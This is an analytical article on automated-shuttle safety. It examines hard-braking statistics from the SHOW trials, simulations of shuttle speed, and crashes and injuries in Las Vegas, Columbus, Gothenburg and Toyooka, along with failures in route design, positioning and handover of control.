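Injuries are too rare to show which limit matters most, so researchers have turned to hard braking, which is more frequent. In *Evaluating Safety Performance of Automated Shuttles Through Hard Braking Analysis*, Sekadakis, Ziakopoulos and Yannis counted every deceleration above 3 m/s² at ten SHOW sites. They found 4,820 hard-braking events in 1,796 site-days of vehicle data (one site-day is one day of operation at one site), an average of 2.7 per site-day.

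The events were very unevenly spread, with a variance about 20 times the mean. A simple model of random counts expects the two to be equal. The researchers therefore used a negative binomial model, which allows for the extra variation. Their fitted equation is

$$\ln(\text{expected events per day}) = -4.938 + 0.292\,v + 0.052\,a + \text{site}$$

Here *v* is the shuttle's average speed that day in km/h, *a* is the variance of its acceleration, and the last term is a constant for each site. The constant is zero for Linköping, Sweden, which is the reference site.

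Since the left side is a logarithm, adding to the right side multiplies the expected count. One extra km/h multiplies it by *e*^0.292, or 1.34, which is an increase of 34%. Moving from Linköping to Klagenfurt, in Austria, adds 6.179 and so multiplies the count by about 480. To get the same increase from speed alone, a shuttle in Linköping would have to average

$$\frac{6.179}{0.292} \approx 21 \text{ km/h}$$

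more than it did. That is more than the speed cap at many shuttle sites, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast of what a faster shuttle would do. It only shows how large the difference between sites is.

The table gives the same conversion for every site. The daily counts come from a poster by Sekadakis and colleagues on the same data.

| Site | Hard-braking events per day | Ratio to Linköping at equal speed and acceleration variance | Equivalent increase in average speed |
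|---|---|---|---|
| Linköping | 0.06 | 1 | 0 km/h |
| Tampere | 5.2 | 4 | 5 km/h |
| Brno | 0.6 | 5 | 5 km/h |
| Les Mureaux | 1.9 | 15 | 9 km/h |
| Carabanchel (Madrid) | 1.9 | 26 | 11 km/h |
| Karlsruhe | 3.3 | 60 | 14 km/h |
| Trikala | 6.3 | 168 | 18 km/h |
| Graz | 13.1 | 388 | 20 km/h |
| Pörtschach | 9.6 | 427 | 21 km/h |
| Klagenfurt | 15.4 | 483 | 21 km/h |

The site term covers more than the streets, so it does not show that the geofence matters much more than the speed cap. Carabanchel is a bus depot where, according to UITP, the operator ran a converted minibus and a full-size 12-metre bus, while other sites used small purpose-built shuttles. The model's Carabanchel term therefore combines the effects of the place, the two unusual vehicles and their software. Klagenfurt and Pörtschach, both in the Austrian region of Carinthia, have nearly the same value for the site term. Similar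 streets could explain that, but so could similar vehicles or settings.

The model also has no term for distance driven. A site that ran its shuttles for eight hours a day would record more hard braking than one that ran them for four, even on an identical street. The missing term also affects the speed figure. At an average of 10 km/h, one more km/h means 10% more distance in the same number of hours, so the 34% increase would shrink to about 22% when measured per kilometre.

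The effects of speed and place are hard to separate in Tampere. Its shuttles braked hard about 90 times as often per day as Linköping's, but its site ratio is only 4. In the model, faster driving and more variable acceleration account for the rest of the difference. If a busy road in Tampere forced the shuttles to speed up and slow down more, the road caused some of that remaining difference.

Holding acceleration variance constant is a problem because every hard stop increases it, so the model is partly using hard braking to predict itself.

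The two accounts of the study also differ on how many events a faster shuttle adds. The paper gives 0.155 extra events a day for each km/h and 0.863 for each unit of acceleration variance, whereas the 2024 presentation by Sekadakis and colleagues reverses the two figures. The presentation must be right, because in a model of this kind the added events equal the coefficient times the expected count, and speed has by far the larger coefficient. Each extra km/h therefore goes with nearly one more hard stop a day at an average site, rather than the roughly one a week that the paper's figure implies.

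This is still an association, because nobody assigned the shuttles to faster and slower days. Each site has its own term, so the speed coefficient comes mainly from comparing days at the same site, and those days also differed in traffic, weather and perhaps in who was aboard. Hard braking can also lower a shuttle's average speed. If it does, the real effect of speed could be larger than the estimate.

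Average speed is also different from the cap. A shuttle with a 15 km/h cap that spends a third of its time at stops can't average more than 10 km/h. Raising the cap to 18 km/h raises that maximum to 12 km/h, but on a congested street the actual average may not change at all. The cap matters most when someone steps out in front of a shuttle on a clear stretch of road, and the day's average is a poor guide to how fast the shuttle is moving then.

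Finally, hard braking is only an indirect measure of danger. A shuttle may brake hard because it detected a cyclist late or misidentified a branch as an obstacle. It may also have braked as designed. Trials also define hard braking differently. The recorder in the Las Vegas shuttle had a threshold of about 4 m/s², so it would have missed some stops that counted as hard in Europe.

Hard braking was a poor guide to accidents within SHOW. Linköping had 46 hard-braking events in roughly 790 days, yet two of the project's ten accidents happened there. Graz, Pörtschach and Trikala together had 2,306 events and none of the accidents. With so few accidents, this could easily be chance, but it is a reason not to rank the sites' risk by hard braking.

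### Simulating a faster shuttle

In a simulation, researchers can change the speed and keep everything else the same. In *Analyzing the safety effects of different operating speeds for an autonomous shuttle*, Oikonomou, Sekadakis and colleagues (2025) simulated a shuttle service in Villaverde, a district of Madrid, at 15, 30 and 45 km/h. They repeated each speed with different shares of automated cars in the surrounding traffic, from 0% to 100%.

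The simulation doesn't produce crashes, so software checks the simulated vehicles' paths for conflicts, moments when two vehicles come so close in space and time that they would collide or nearly collide if neither reacted. *Safety impacts of autonomous shuttle bus with different operational speeds* (Oikonomou, Sekadakis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, includes the coefficients. The shuttle had 41% fewer conflicts at 30 km/h than at 15 km/h, and 48% fewer at 45 km/h than at 15 km/h.

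The researchers attribute this to a faster shuttle keeping pace with the traffic around it. When a vehicle does 15 km/h on a street where everyone else does 40, the others keep catching up with it and have to brake or pull out. In a 2024 presentation of the real SHOW data, Sekadakis and colleagues also linked higher speeds to fewer conflicts, even though higher speeds went with more hard braking.

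Conflicts differ in how badly they would injure people, so these results don't show that a speed cap makes a shuttle more dangerous. As a rough correction, the table below uses Monfort and Mueller's pedestrian injury curve to multiply the relative number of conflicts by the risk of serious or fatal injury to a pedestrian at each speed.

| Shuttle speed | Conflicts relative to 15 km/h | Risk of serious or fatal injury if the shuttle hits a pedestrian at this speed | Conflicts × risk, relative to 15 km/h |
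|---|---|---|---|
| 15 km/h | 1.00 | 5% | 1.0 |
| 30 km/h | 0.59 | 16% | 2.0 |
| 45 km/h | 0.52 | 44% | 4.7 |

By this calculation, the harm doubles at 30 km/h and nearly quintuples at 45 km/h, even though conflicts become rarer. The calculation assumes that the same share of conflicts ends in an impact at every speed, and that the shuttle hits the pedestrian without slowing down first. It also applies a conflict count for vehicles to pedestrians, whose encounters with a shuttle may change quite differently with speed. Because a faster shuttle needs more room to stop, speed could well add more harm than this calculation shows.

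The simulation also has weaknesses, because its coefficients for individual road features are unreliable. Each additional lane multiplies the number of conflicts by more than 100, which usually means that the model can't separate road features that occur together. This also casts doubt on the finding that traffic lights were associated with 88% fewer conflicts than give-way signs, which would make the choice of junctions more important than the choice of speed. The speed comparison is sounder, because the researchers set the speeds themselves and ran each one on the same network.

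In *Predicting Conflict Severity and Safety Impacts of Automated Vehicles*, Sekadakis, Oikonomou and colleagues looked at severity more directly by simulating five SHOW sites. They called a conflict severe if the vehicles were a second or less from colliding. Adding shuttles to the traffic lowered the odds that a conflict was severe by about 9%. The researchers conclude that slow shuttles cause more but milder encounters.

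The evidence that the shuttles' conflicts were milder is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. The shuttles' effect on the average time left before a collision was not statistically significant at the 5% level. In Graz and at the Carabanchel depot, severe conflicts were more frequent per kilometre than mild ones, even though the paper describes Carabanchel's as mostly mild. The time left before a collision also doesn't account for speed, and being one second from impact is much less dangerous at 10 km/h than at 50 km/h.

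Here too the result depended on where the shuttle ran. Conflicts per kilometre rose by 27% on the edge-of-town route in Trikala, where a slow shuttle shares the road with ordinary traffic. They fell by 5% on the campus in Linköping.

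## When do a safety stop or a low speed themselves cause harm?

A stationary shuttle can't run anyone over, so manufacturers designed shuttles to stop for almost every problem. But people aboard can fall when a shuttle brakes hard, as a passenger did in Columbus, Ohio, in February 2020. Other vehicles can also run into a shuttle once it has stopped, as happened in Las Vegas in November 2017.

### The Las Vegas collision

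On 8 November 2017, its first day of carrying passengers, the shuttle turned onto South 6th Street with seven passengers and an attendant aboard. A delivery truck ahead was backing into an alley. The NTSB reconstructed what followed from Navya's incident report, onboard video and interviews.

The shuttle tracked the truck continuously from 45 metres away and began to slow at 30 metres. At 3.1 metres it was moving at 0.56 mph (0.9 km/h), and the attendant pressed an emergency stop button as a precaution. The shuttle stopped, but the truck kept coming. The attendant and passengers waved at the driver, and the attendant struck the window. Eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped, the truck's right front tyre hit it.

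The truck moved about 3 metres in those 11 seconds, an average of roughly 1 km/h. Jeff Zurschmeide, a journalist aboard, wrote in Digital Trends' *I was on the self-driving bus that crashed in Vegas* that the shuttle had about 20 feet (6 metres) of empty street behind it. The shuttle could have kept its distance for another 20 seconds or so by backing up at the truck's pace. Zurschmeide thought most human drivers would have reversed or at least sounded the horn, and pointed out that the shuttle's software could do neither.

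The shuttle's hardware would have allowed it to reverse and to sound its horn. Either end could serve as the front, and the roof lidars covered the full 360 degrees. But the attendant needed the hand-held controller to steer the shuttle or sound the horn, and he never took it out of its closed compartment at one end of the cabin. The emergency button he pressed could only stop the shuttle, which had almost stopped already.

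The truck driver had made deliveries downtown for at least 15 years. He knew the shuttle was automated, and when he saw it turn onto the street, he assumed it would stop a "reasonable" distance away. He watched the parked cars on the other side, then a pedestrian in the alley, and looked back to the right just as his truck hit the shuttle. Police cited him for backing into a one-way, exit-only alley.

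The NTSB gave the probable cause as the driver backing into the alley and expecting the shuttle to leave him enough room to finish. The contributing cause was that the attendant was not in a position to take manual control in an emergency.

Keolis executive Andreas Mai said the shuttle "stopped as designed", according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Truck Hits Autonomous Shuttle on Launch Day*. He was right, but stopping 3 metres from an obstacle works only if the obstacle stays still.

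The attendant told investigators that he had considered switching to manual mode but had very little time, and that manual mode wasn't meant for emergencies, which was also Keolis policy. Yet the company had told federal regulators that attendants would be positioned where they could take control if needed. This attendant noticed the danger in time but still couldn't prevent the collision, so an attendant's value depends on having the controls within reach as well as on paying attention. Keolis later told attendants to take out the controller at the start of each trip and keep it available.

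Automatic reversing would be harder to justify than a horn, because a shuttle that backs away from a false detection could hit someone behind it, while a needless honk only annoys people. Even so, a stop is safe only if nothing is about to hit the stopped vehicle. Nevada's legal definition of the minimal risk condition allows for this by requiring a "reasonable safe state", which may include a complete stop. The definition covers driverless vehicles whose automation has failed, so it didn't apply to this shuttle, which was working normally with an attendant aboard.

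### The Columbus fall

In February 2020, the city programme Smart Columbus launched two EasyMile shuttles in Linden, a residential neighbourhood. On 20 February, one of them had just left a stop with two passengers and an operator aboard when it braked suddenly at 7.1 mph (11 km/h). A 44-year-old woman slipped from her seat to the floor and sought medical attention.

EasyMile traced the stop to a slight deviation in the steering, which Smart Columbus' *Developing a Safety Plan for Self-Driving Shuttles* (2024) likens to a steering wheel slipping in a car. The shuttle stopped whenever conditions broke one of a set of rules called the "safety chain". Uneven weight aboard or a rough road could contribute to such a stop, so a passenger could be thrown forward even when nothing was in the shuttle's way.

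Five days later, NHTSA suspended passenger service for 16 EasyMile shuttles in 10 states. Shepardson reported for Reuters that the shuttles could still use public roads without passengers. EasyMile took this to mean that NHTSA considered the shuttles safe for other road users. The company stood to benefit from that interpretation, but the suspension did address a danger to the people inside.

Before the Columbus fall, a 76-year-old passenger in Utah was also injured, in July 2019, when an EasyMile shuttle stopped abruptly. The company said the shuttle had detected an obstacle. A Utah official said the shuttle's maximum speed was reduced afterwards, and EasyMile added signs warning of sudden stops.

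NHTSA approved a plan for the shuttles' return in May 2020. Smart Columbus lists these conditions:

- seat belts on all vehicles
- an audio warning that the shuttle may stop suddenly
- more warning signs
- more safety training for operators
- measurement of operators' performance
- an alternative manual remote control

Fox Business' *US agency lets self-driving shuttle resume carrying people* also reports a ban on standing and a software update to prevent the conditions that caused the Columbus stop. Most of these measures reduce the harm from a sudden stop, while the software update is meant to make such stops rarer.

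EasyMile called the stop "the safest response" in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive (2020), and said that subways and trams brake more abruptly. But it also relaxed its safety-chain rules to reduce sudden stops, within what Smart Columbus (2020) calls established safety limits, though Smart Columbus warned that the changes would "not entirely prevent" them. If the relaxed rules were safe enough, the stricter ones had been causing unnecessary stops.

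### What hard braking does to passengers

When a shuttle brakes, an unrestrained passenger keeps moving forward until something stops them. If we ignore friction and any grip on a handrail, they hit the interior at a relative speed of

$$u = \min\left(v,\ \sqrt{2ad}\right)$$

Here *v* is the shuttle's speed before braking, *a* is its deceleration and *d* is the passenger's distance from whatever they hit. For someone 0.8 metres from a partition, in a stop at 1 g (9.8 m/s²), the second term is about 14 km/h. This person therefore hits the partition at the same speed whether the shuttle brakes from 25 km/h or 50 km/h. A speed cap would soften the impact only if it were below about 14 km/h. Braking at 3 m/s² instead would reduce the impact speed to about 8 km/h from either starting speed.

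The best simulations of harm from braking are in *Crash Safety Considerations for Speed-Limited ADS Shuttles*, a study for NHTSA by Reichert, Kan and Park (2024). They simulated braking from 35 mph at 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 g. Belted passengers experienced forces far below those in a crash. At 1 g, an unbelted dummy with more space in front of it slid off a flat bench and hit the interior, though the load on its head was small. Braking without a collision compressed a standing dummy's chest by up to 25 mm, more than the 22 mm that the study uses as a reference value for belted passengers in frontal crashes.

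People can often recover their balance, but the margin is small. *Identifying and Characterizing Types of Balance Recovery Strategies Among Females and Males* cites a recommendation to keep bus acceleration below 2 m/s² for passengers walking with the help of handrails, well below the 3 m/s² that counts as hard braking. Volunteers in the study recovered more often from the strongest braking than from the strongest acceleration, so people may tolerate braking somewhat better.

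*Autonomous Shuttle Operation for Vulnerable Populations (2024)* describes a passenger, standing to look at the scenery, who suffered minor injuries when an emergency stop threw them off balance even though they were holding a support ring. Sudden braking on that service often followed the loss of precise satellite positioning, because the shuttle braked to avoid leaving its route. The limit that kept the shuttle on its route therefore also endangered its passengers.

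*Human Response to Longitudinal Perturbations of Standing Passengers on Public Transport* cites an estimate of 0.3 to 0.5 falls per million passenger-kilometres on ordinary buses, which allows a rough comparison. If each of the 16 suspended EasyMile shuttles had carried 32,827 riders a year, as the one in Las Vegas did, and every rider had travelled the full 4.7 km of the Linden route, the total would have been about 2.5 million passenger-kilometres a year. Buses would have about one fall over that distance. EasyMile's American shuttles had at least two reported injuries from sudden stops in eight months, and they probably carried far fewer people than this. Their rate was therefore probably higher than that of buses, although two injuries are too few to estimate it well.

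### The energy of other vehicles

A speed cap limits the shuttle's kinetic energy but not the energy of vehicles that hit it. A 1,570 kg Toyota Camry at 40 mph (64 km/h) carries about 250 kJ, more than three times as much as a loaded 3,000 kg shuttle at 25 km/h.

How badly a collision shakes the shuttle's passengers depends largely on how much it changes the shuttle's speed. If a vehicle hits the shuttle from behind and the two briefly move together, conservation of momentum gives

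$$\Delta v = \frac{m_c}{m_c + m_s}\,(v_c - v_s)$$

where *m* is mass, *v* is speed, and the subscripts *c* and *s* stand for the striking vehicle and the shuttle. The table applies this to the Camry and to a 2,730 kg Dodge Ram pickup hitting a 2,722 kg shuttle. Reichert and colleagues used vehicles of these masses.

| Shuttle's speed | Hit by Camry at 40 km/h | Hit by pickup at 40 km/h | Hit by Camry at 64 km/h | Hit by pickup at 64 km/h |
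|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 15 km/h | 20 km/h | 23 km/h | 32 km/h |
| 12 km/h | 10 km/h | 14 km/h | 19 km/h | 26 km/h |
| 25 km/h | 5 km/h | 8 km/h | 14 km/h | 20 km/h |

When a Camry travelling at 40 km/h hits a shuttle from behind, the shuttle's speed changes nearly three times as much if the shuttle is stationary as it does if the shuttle is moving at 25 km/h. A slow shuttle also gives the driver behind less time to react and may encourage risky overtaking. U.S. DOT's *Configure Automated Shuttle Speed and Signaling Systems to Improve Shuttle interactions* (2025) discusses this problem in Rochester, Minnesota.

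Reichert and colleagues ran 72 main crash simulations in which a Camry hit a stationary shuttle from the front, side or rear at 25 to 40 mph. They used six generic shuttles, weighing from 1,361 to 11,793 kg. Heavier shuttles fared better. In side impacts at 25 mph, the lightest shuttle reached 6.5 m/s, while a 3,856 kg shuttle reached 3.2 m/s. The momentum formula gives 6.0 and 3.2 m/s, so it is a fair guide to the speed a shuttle reaches.

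They then applied the recorded motion to simulated passengers. Their main measure of head injury was HIC15, which combines the strength and duration of the head's acceleration, with reference values of 500 and 700. Belted passengers stayed below 500 in every case. Unbelted passengers facing a rigid interior exceeded 700 in most frontal impacts, and in rear impacts at 30 mph or more in the 2,722 kg shuttle. With an energy-absorbing interior, frontal impacts produced values above 500 only in the lightest shuttle, at the higher speeds.

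Seat belts and padding can protect passengers from other vehicles in a way that a speed cap can't. But US rules base crash protection requirements partly on the vehicle's own maximum speed. A vehicle under 1,361 kg that can't exceed 25 mph has to meet only a limited set of them, even if it shares a road with much faster cars. Most trial shuttles were heavier than that, but some, like the one in Las Vegas, were exempt from the usual standards.

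The speed cap is still useful. When the lightest simulated shuttle drove into a rigid wall at 25 mph, its peak deceleration was 23 g, compared with 10 g when a Camry hit the stationary shuttle at 40 mph. Slowing down also reduces the closing speed in a head-on collision. The simulations used generic models that the researchers built on the chassis of a Toyota Yaris and a Chevrolet Silverado, because no detailed models of actual shuttles existed.

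### Is a needless stop better than a missed obstacle?

EasyMile said after both the Utah and Columbus stops that its shuttles had done what they were programmed to do. The reasoning is that a needless stop does little harm, while failing to stop for a person could be fatal.

To test it, let *q* be the chance that a detected object is a person, *H* the chance of serious injury if the shuttle hits them, and *C* the chance that a hard stop seriously injures someone aboard or in another vehicle. Looking only at serious injuries, and assuming that the stop would prevent the collision, braking hard is worthwhile when

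$$q > \frac{C}{H}$$

The SHOW project reported 4,820 hard-braking events and no serious injuries, so by the rule of three *C* was probably no higher than about 1 in 1,600 there. The pedestrian injury curve gives an *H* of about 11% at 25 km/h. Braking hard is then worthwhile if the chance that the object is a person is more than about 1 in 180. The manufacturers' reasoning would therefore hold even if 99 of every 100 such stops were false alarms.

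A tight speed cap weakens the case for braking hard at every doubtful object, because hitting one at low speed does less damage. At 12 km/h, *H* falls to about 4%, and the threshold rises to about 1 in 60 if *C* stays the same. *C* should fall somewhat too, but that would offset only part of the rise.

False stops can also be very common. *WATonoBus (2023)* describes a trial at Aalto University in Finland in which snowflakes, heavy rain and flying leaves caused frequent emergency stops over just 365 km. MnDOT (2024), Minnesota's transport department, found that its test shuttle slowed or stopped for snow and for exhaust fumes on very cold days. In a snow shower, the chance that any one detection is a person could easily be below 1 in 180. But it would be reckless to make the software ignore faint objects in snow, because people are also harder to see then. It would be better to slow down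 before the sensors become unreliable, or to end the service.

*C* depends on who is aboard. A belted adult is in little danger from a stop, but an older person standing in the aisle may be badly hurt. Attendants are especially at risk because they often stand, as the one in Las Vegas did. Both people hurt in the SHOW project were safety drivers, so a rule that protects only passengers can miss the safety driver, who rides the shuttle all day.

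Whether a stop causes harm also depends on who is behind the shuttle. A following driver can often see a pedestrian step out and expect the shuttle to brake, but won't expect it to brake for a leaf. *Impacts of Riding Comfort on the Attitudes of Riders, Drivers, and Pedestrians (2023)* interviewed 161 people before and after a shuttle ride in Dunedin, Florida. Abrupt braking worried them more when they imagined themselves as drivers sharing the road with the shuttle than as riders or pedestrians. Columbus told drivers to keep a safe distance from its shuttles because of unplanned stops, and an independent review led it to equip the shuttles with warning triangles to place on the road behind them when they stop.

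To estimate these risks, operators need to record why each stop happened. Hong and Klauer (2022), in *Evaluation Tool Kit for Automated Shuttle Transit Readiness of the Area*, count an emergency stop as valid if the shuttle reacts to another road user or a potential conflict. They count it as invalid if it results from a sensor error or an oversensitive response to something like blowing leaves, and perhaps also if the cause is unknown. A stop for a steering deviation doesn't clearly fit either category, since the shuttle may have a real fault even when nothing is in its way.

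Gentle braking is also usually an option. At 7.1 mph, a shuttle needs about 1.7 metres to stop at 3 m/s² and 2.5 metres at 2 m/s². If the road ahead is clear, the extra 0.8 metres is worth accepting because passengers are less likely to fall. A slight steering deviation could therefore trigger gentle braking, with hard braking reserved for a nearby obstacle or a large deviation. The software would still have to distinguish small faults from dangerous ones. On the service for vulnerable passengers, a path-planning failure once made the shuttle swerve by nearly 45 degrees, almost throwing the operator from his seat. Gentle braking might not have been enough in that case.

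## What goes wrong at the edge of the permitted conditions?

Sudden stops can hurt people even when a shuttle is exactly where it should be. Boundary failures start differently, when a vehicle leaves its operating domain or is wrong about being inside it. They came about in four ways in the trials:

- Planners drew the domain too wide, so it included traffic the vehicle couldn't handle.
- The street, the season or the weather changed after the planners had approved the route.
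- The vehicle couldn't work out its own position.
- Control passed badly between the software and the person aboard.

One accident can involve several of these problems. The crash of a self-driving bus in Gothenburg, Sweden, on 25 May 2026 involved at least two: the route was too demanding, and the safety driver did not take over.

### A domain drawn too wide

Västtrafik, the region's public transport agency, ran the Gothenburg trial with the operator Vy Buss. The bus was a Turkish Karsan e-ATAK with driving software by Adastec. It was 8 metres long, held 52 passengers and drove at up to 40 km/h, making it larger and faster than the shuttles in Las Vegas and Columbus. A safety driver sat in the driver's seat. According to Drive Sweden's project slides, *Autonomous Bus in Gothenburg* (2025), the service was due to start in August 2025, with tests with nobody in that seat to follow by spring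 2026.

The first route ran through the Gårda district, from the central station to Liseberg. *Karsan e-ATAK Now Live in Gothenburg* (Willetts, 2025) gives its length as 4 km, with seven stops. On 23 October 2025, something went wrong there during a low-speed test drive in clear weather. About six Vy employees, the safety driver and an Adastec technician were aboard. What happened is not public, but The Machine Record's *An incident with Vy's autonomous bus on Underåsgatan in Gothenburg*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, lists some of the questions Vy then sent to Adastec. Vy asked how anyone could be sure that the problem lay in obstacle avoidance alone, and whether the bus would be safe to run with a new lidar mount.

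The project then moved to a new route. Västtrafik explained on its project page that carrying passengers would require a "less complex traffic environment". The new route ran about 2.6 km from Gustaf Adolfs torg, a central square, to Chalmers, according to Magyarbusz.info's *Swedish Transport Authority Halts Gothenburg Autonomous Bus Project*, which draws on the Swedish trade magazine Bussmagasinet. The bus drove in the city without passengers from March.

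Vy's internal investigation, which the Swedish regulator released in November 2026, places the crash on Aschebergsgatan, a street that leads to Chalmers and isn't in Gårda. Several news reports, including Brussels Signal's *Tram hits self-driving bus on first day of passenger service in Gothenburg*, are almost certainly wrong to put the bus on the old Gårda route that day. EVMagz names the Gårda route too, but puts the collision at Kapellplatsen, a square on Aschebergsgatan. Both routes had the line number 169, which probably explains the confusion.

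The first passengers boarded on 25 May. The Machine Record's *A tram ran into the back of Vy's autonomous bus in Gothenburg* summarises what Vy's investigators found. About an hour into the service, the bus was driving itself down Aschebergsgatan when an amphibious tour bus came the other way. The safety driver pressed the brake lightly to slow down. The tour bus came close to the centre line as it passed, and the software braked hard, bringing Vy's bus from 27 km/h to a stop in 2.84 seconds. A tram about 12 metres behind, travelling at 28 km/h, hit it from behind at about 22 km/h. Nobody was seriously hurt, though passengers went to emergency care for a check-up.

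The mean deceleration was

$$\bar a = \frac{27/3.6}{2.84} = \frac{7.5}{2.84} \approx 2.6 \text{ m/s}^2$$

The bus's mean deceleration of 2.6 m/s² is below the 3 m/s² that counts as hard braking in the European shuttle data, although the peak must have been higher. At a constant 2.6 m/s², the bus would have covered 10.7 metres while stopping. The tram therefore travelled about 22.7 metres before hitting the bus, which would take 2.9 seconds at 28 km/h or 3.7 seconds at 22 km/h, so the bus had probably only just stopped.

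With a gap of only twelve metres, even a tram that could brake as hard as the bus would have hit it if the tram's driver took more than about 1.4 seconds to respond. If the bus had braked more gently, at 1 m/s², a tram driver who responded as this one did would probably have stopped in time. The bus would have needed 28 metres to stop, so this assumes that the road ahead was clear for that distance and that the tour bus stayed on its own side.

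Karsan defended its vehicle in a statement quoted in Sustainable Bus' *Karsan autonomous bus involved in Gothenburg tram collision*, saying that the driving system had "functioned as designed" and that the tram had followed too closely. Vy's investigators also thought the tram had probably been too close, but added that the hard braking may have disrupted traffic. Keolis had defended the Las Vegas shuttle similarly. Both companies may have been right that the software did what it was designed to do, but the design might still be unsuitable for the street.

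Transportstyrelsen (the Swedish Transport Agency) withdrew the permit, as Ålandstidningen's *Självkörande buss krockade* (2026) reported on 3 July. The crash was only part of the reason. According to Magyarbusz.info, the agency had found problems during the approval process with how the bus behaved in certain traffic situations and with the safety driver's ability to intervene. Changes followed, but the agency concluded from the crash that the risks remained. Vy had listed this type of situation in its risk assessments and relied on the safety driver taking control as one of its most important safeguards, but the driver did not take control.

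The agency's guidance for applicants helps explain how a bus can lose its permit over a crash that somebody else may have caused. Under Transportstyrelsen's *Kompletterande upplysningar för ansökan om tillstånd för försöksverksamhet med automatiserade fordon* (2023), an applicant must show that the route will be at least as safe as it is today and that the trial won't cause significant disruption. A bus that makes ordinary following distances dangerous can fail this test even if the driver behind is legally at fault for every collision.

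Västtrafik gave up the city-centre trial, though it hopes to continue testing in another form. Tu.no's *Göteborg gir opp selvkjørende buss* reports that the project leader, Per Nyrenius, concluded that traffic in central Gothenburg is too complex for the current technology. His conclusion has support beyond a single crash, because the project had already left one route for being too complex and the regulator already had doubts about the bus. Tu.no's *Norge får første selvkjørende buss i Europa* (2026) reports that Norway had cleared the same model to run in Stavanger without a safety driver, which suggests that the streets made much of the difference.

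Still, "too complex" is a judgement made in hindsight, and another city can't easily apply it before choosing a street. Under the Swedish guidance, applicants should name the streets they will use and describe what their system can't do. Limiting a shuttle to listed streets doesn't rule out meeting an oncoming vehicle close to the centre line, which can happen on any two-way road.

The Machine Record's *An autonomous bus struck a stone wall on its first day* describes a similar encounter that went wrong in Toyooka, Japan, on 9 November 2026. One of Autonomous A2Z's ROii shuttles, on its first day of public service in the hot-spring resort of Kinosaki Onsen, detected a large oncoming truck, steered left to avoid it and scraped along a stone wall. The six passengers and two crew members were unhurt, and the city suspended the service.

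The Gothenburg bus braked for an oncoming vehicle and the Toyooka shuttle steered away from one, and each had a collision. The software might have handled either situation better, for example by slowing earlier, but planners could have removed the problem by choosing a wider street or a one-way loop. The Toyooka scrape might have had a different cause, such as a poor estimate of the distance to the wall.

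The accidents in Las Vegas, Gothenburg and Toyooka all happened on the first day with passengers. This pattern probably comes partly from press coverage, since a minor collision in the fifth month attracts fewer reporters. In Gothenburg, at least, the software had been through weeks of practice runs in the city before anyone boarded.

### Changes along the route

A route that suits a shuttle in August can become unsuitable by October. *Autonomous Shuttle Operation for Vulnerable Populations* describes a 13-week pilot that carried about 1,500 passengers between two residential communities and a medical centre. The shuttle was limited to 18 km/h and ran only on sunny or cloudy days. Its manufacturer refused to release the operating data, so the evidence comes from what the operators saw.

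Manholes on part of the route gave off steam in cold weather, and the lidar sometimes registered the steam as a solid obstacle. The shuttle would brake, set off and brake again until an operator drove it through by hand. Roadside rubbish and tree branches had a similar effect, even when the branches didn't block the road. Snow and falling leaves caused the same trouble in the Finnish trial described earlier. The 13-week pilot closed early, on 28 October, because winter was coming.

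A geofence can't prevent problems that arise while the shuttle is on its route. The map records the street as it was on the day somebody scanned it, but the street keeps changing. During the pilot, roadworks blocked the shuttle, which couldn't drive around them, and altered the surroundings that its lidar had to match against the map. At one corner, a construction wall left the lane clear but hid everything on the right. A car suddenly appeared from behind the wall and frightened the operator, who was turning there.

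Most of these changes made the shuttle too cautious, but a fallen traffic cone had the opposite effect. The shuttle detected the cone and correctly stopped, then set off again and crushed it. It seems to have stopped detecting the cone once it was in a blind spot, and treated it as gone. A person lying that close to the vehicle might have been just as hard to detect.

A shuttle's operator can do more about a change that comes slowly. Roadworks and growing branches usually leave time to reinspect the route, cut back vegetation or update the map, and forecasts give some warning of snow. Steam can appear in seconds, so only the vehicle or the person aboard can respond to it.

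### Losing track of position

A Navya bus in Trelleborg, in southern Sweden, could not run from November to April, about half of a trial that lasted from September 2022 to June 2023. The municipality told the regulator that the bus had trouble establishing its position, which made it unsafe in traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Trelleborg's Navya self-driving bus line stopped for about five months*. The bus also had charging problems. In January, Navya announced that it was in financial difficulty, and for a long time nobody could supply parts or repairs. Positioning was therefore only one of the causes, and a financially stable manufacturer might have fixed it sooner.

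Keeping the bus off the road was the right response, and no harm occurred. But counting harm per month would make the bus look safer than it was, because the count would include the five months it was idle.

Losing its position is worse for a shuttle than losing most other information, because its path, speed caps and stop lines are all tied to places on the map. If its position estimate is two metres off, the shuttle may apply all of them in the wrong place.

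The 13-week pilot showed that a shuttle with several positioning methods can still lose track of its position. On part of the route, it often lost its connection to the base station that corrected its satellite position, and without those corrections the position was accurate only to within metres. Bad weather made signal loss more frequent. The lidar worked without the station, but at four-way intersections it couldn't detect enough features to match against the map.

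Operators had to drive across some intersections by hand. An intersection is an awkward place for the automation to reach its limit because the shuttle is most exposed to other traffic there. It may stop in the path of crossing cars or, if it continues without a reliable position, enter the wrong lane.

### Handing over control

The person aboard is the backup for all of these failures, but a handover takes time. Even if the Gothenburg driver had realised after 1.5 seconds that the bus was braking too hard and had immediately released the brakes, the bus would already have slowed from 27 to about 13 km/h, assuming the mean deceleration. A tram that had been travelling at 28 km/h was close behind.

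Taking over would have been much more useful when the tour bus first appeared. The driver pressed the brake lightly then, but left the automated system in charge. To do better, the driver would have had to predict both what the tour bus would do and how the software would react to it. An experienced bus driver might see nothing unusual in an oncoming vehicle near the centre line, and so have no reason to take over.

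Transportstyrelsen requires an applicant who relies on a driver to reduce a risk to submit the relevant parts of the driver's training and the requirements the driver must meet. An instruction to take over in critical situations isn't enough if the situation only becomes critical once the software brakes. The training would have to name specific triggers, such as any large oncoming vehicle when a tram is behind the shuttle.

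Returning control to the software is also risky. In the 13-week pilot, an operator who had driven around an obstacle had to bring the shuttle within 3 metres of its route and within 10 degrees of the right heading before restarting automated mode. If the positioning system had failed and the operator hadn't noticed, the shuttle could brake hard or turn sharply. The swerve of nearly 45 degrees described earlier happened after a return to automated mode.

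The shuttle's layout made such mistakes more likely. The satellite status screen was above the operator's head, so checking it meant looking away from the road. The operator sat on a backup seat without a backrest and found the button for restarting the shuttle awkward to reach. Fixing these problems would cost less than improving the automation.

The operator still had to make some decisions in automated mode. At certain junctions, the shuttle would stop but couldn't interpret the traffic from the side, so the operator had to decide when it should set off, which was the most dangerous judgement on the route. The shuttle then steered itself across.

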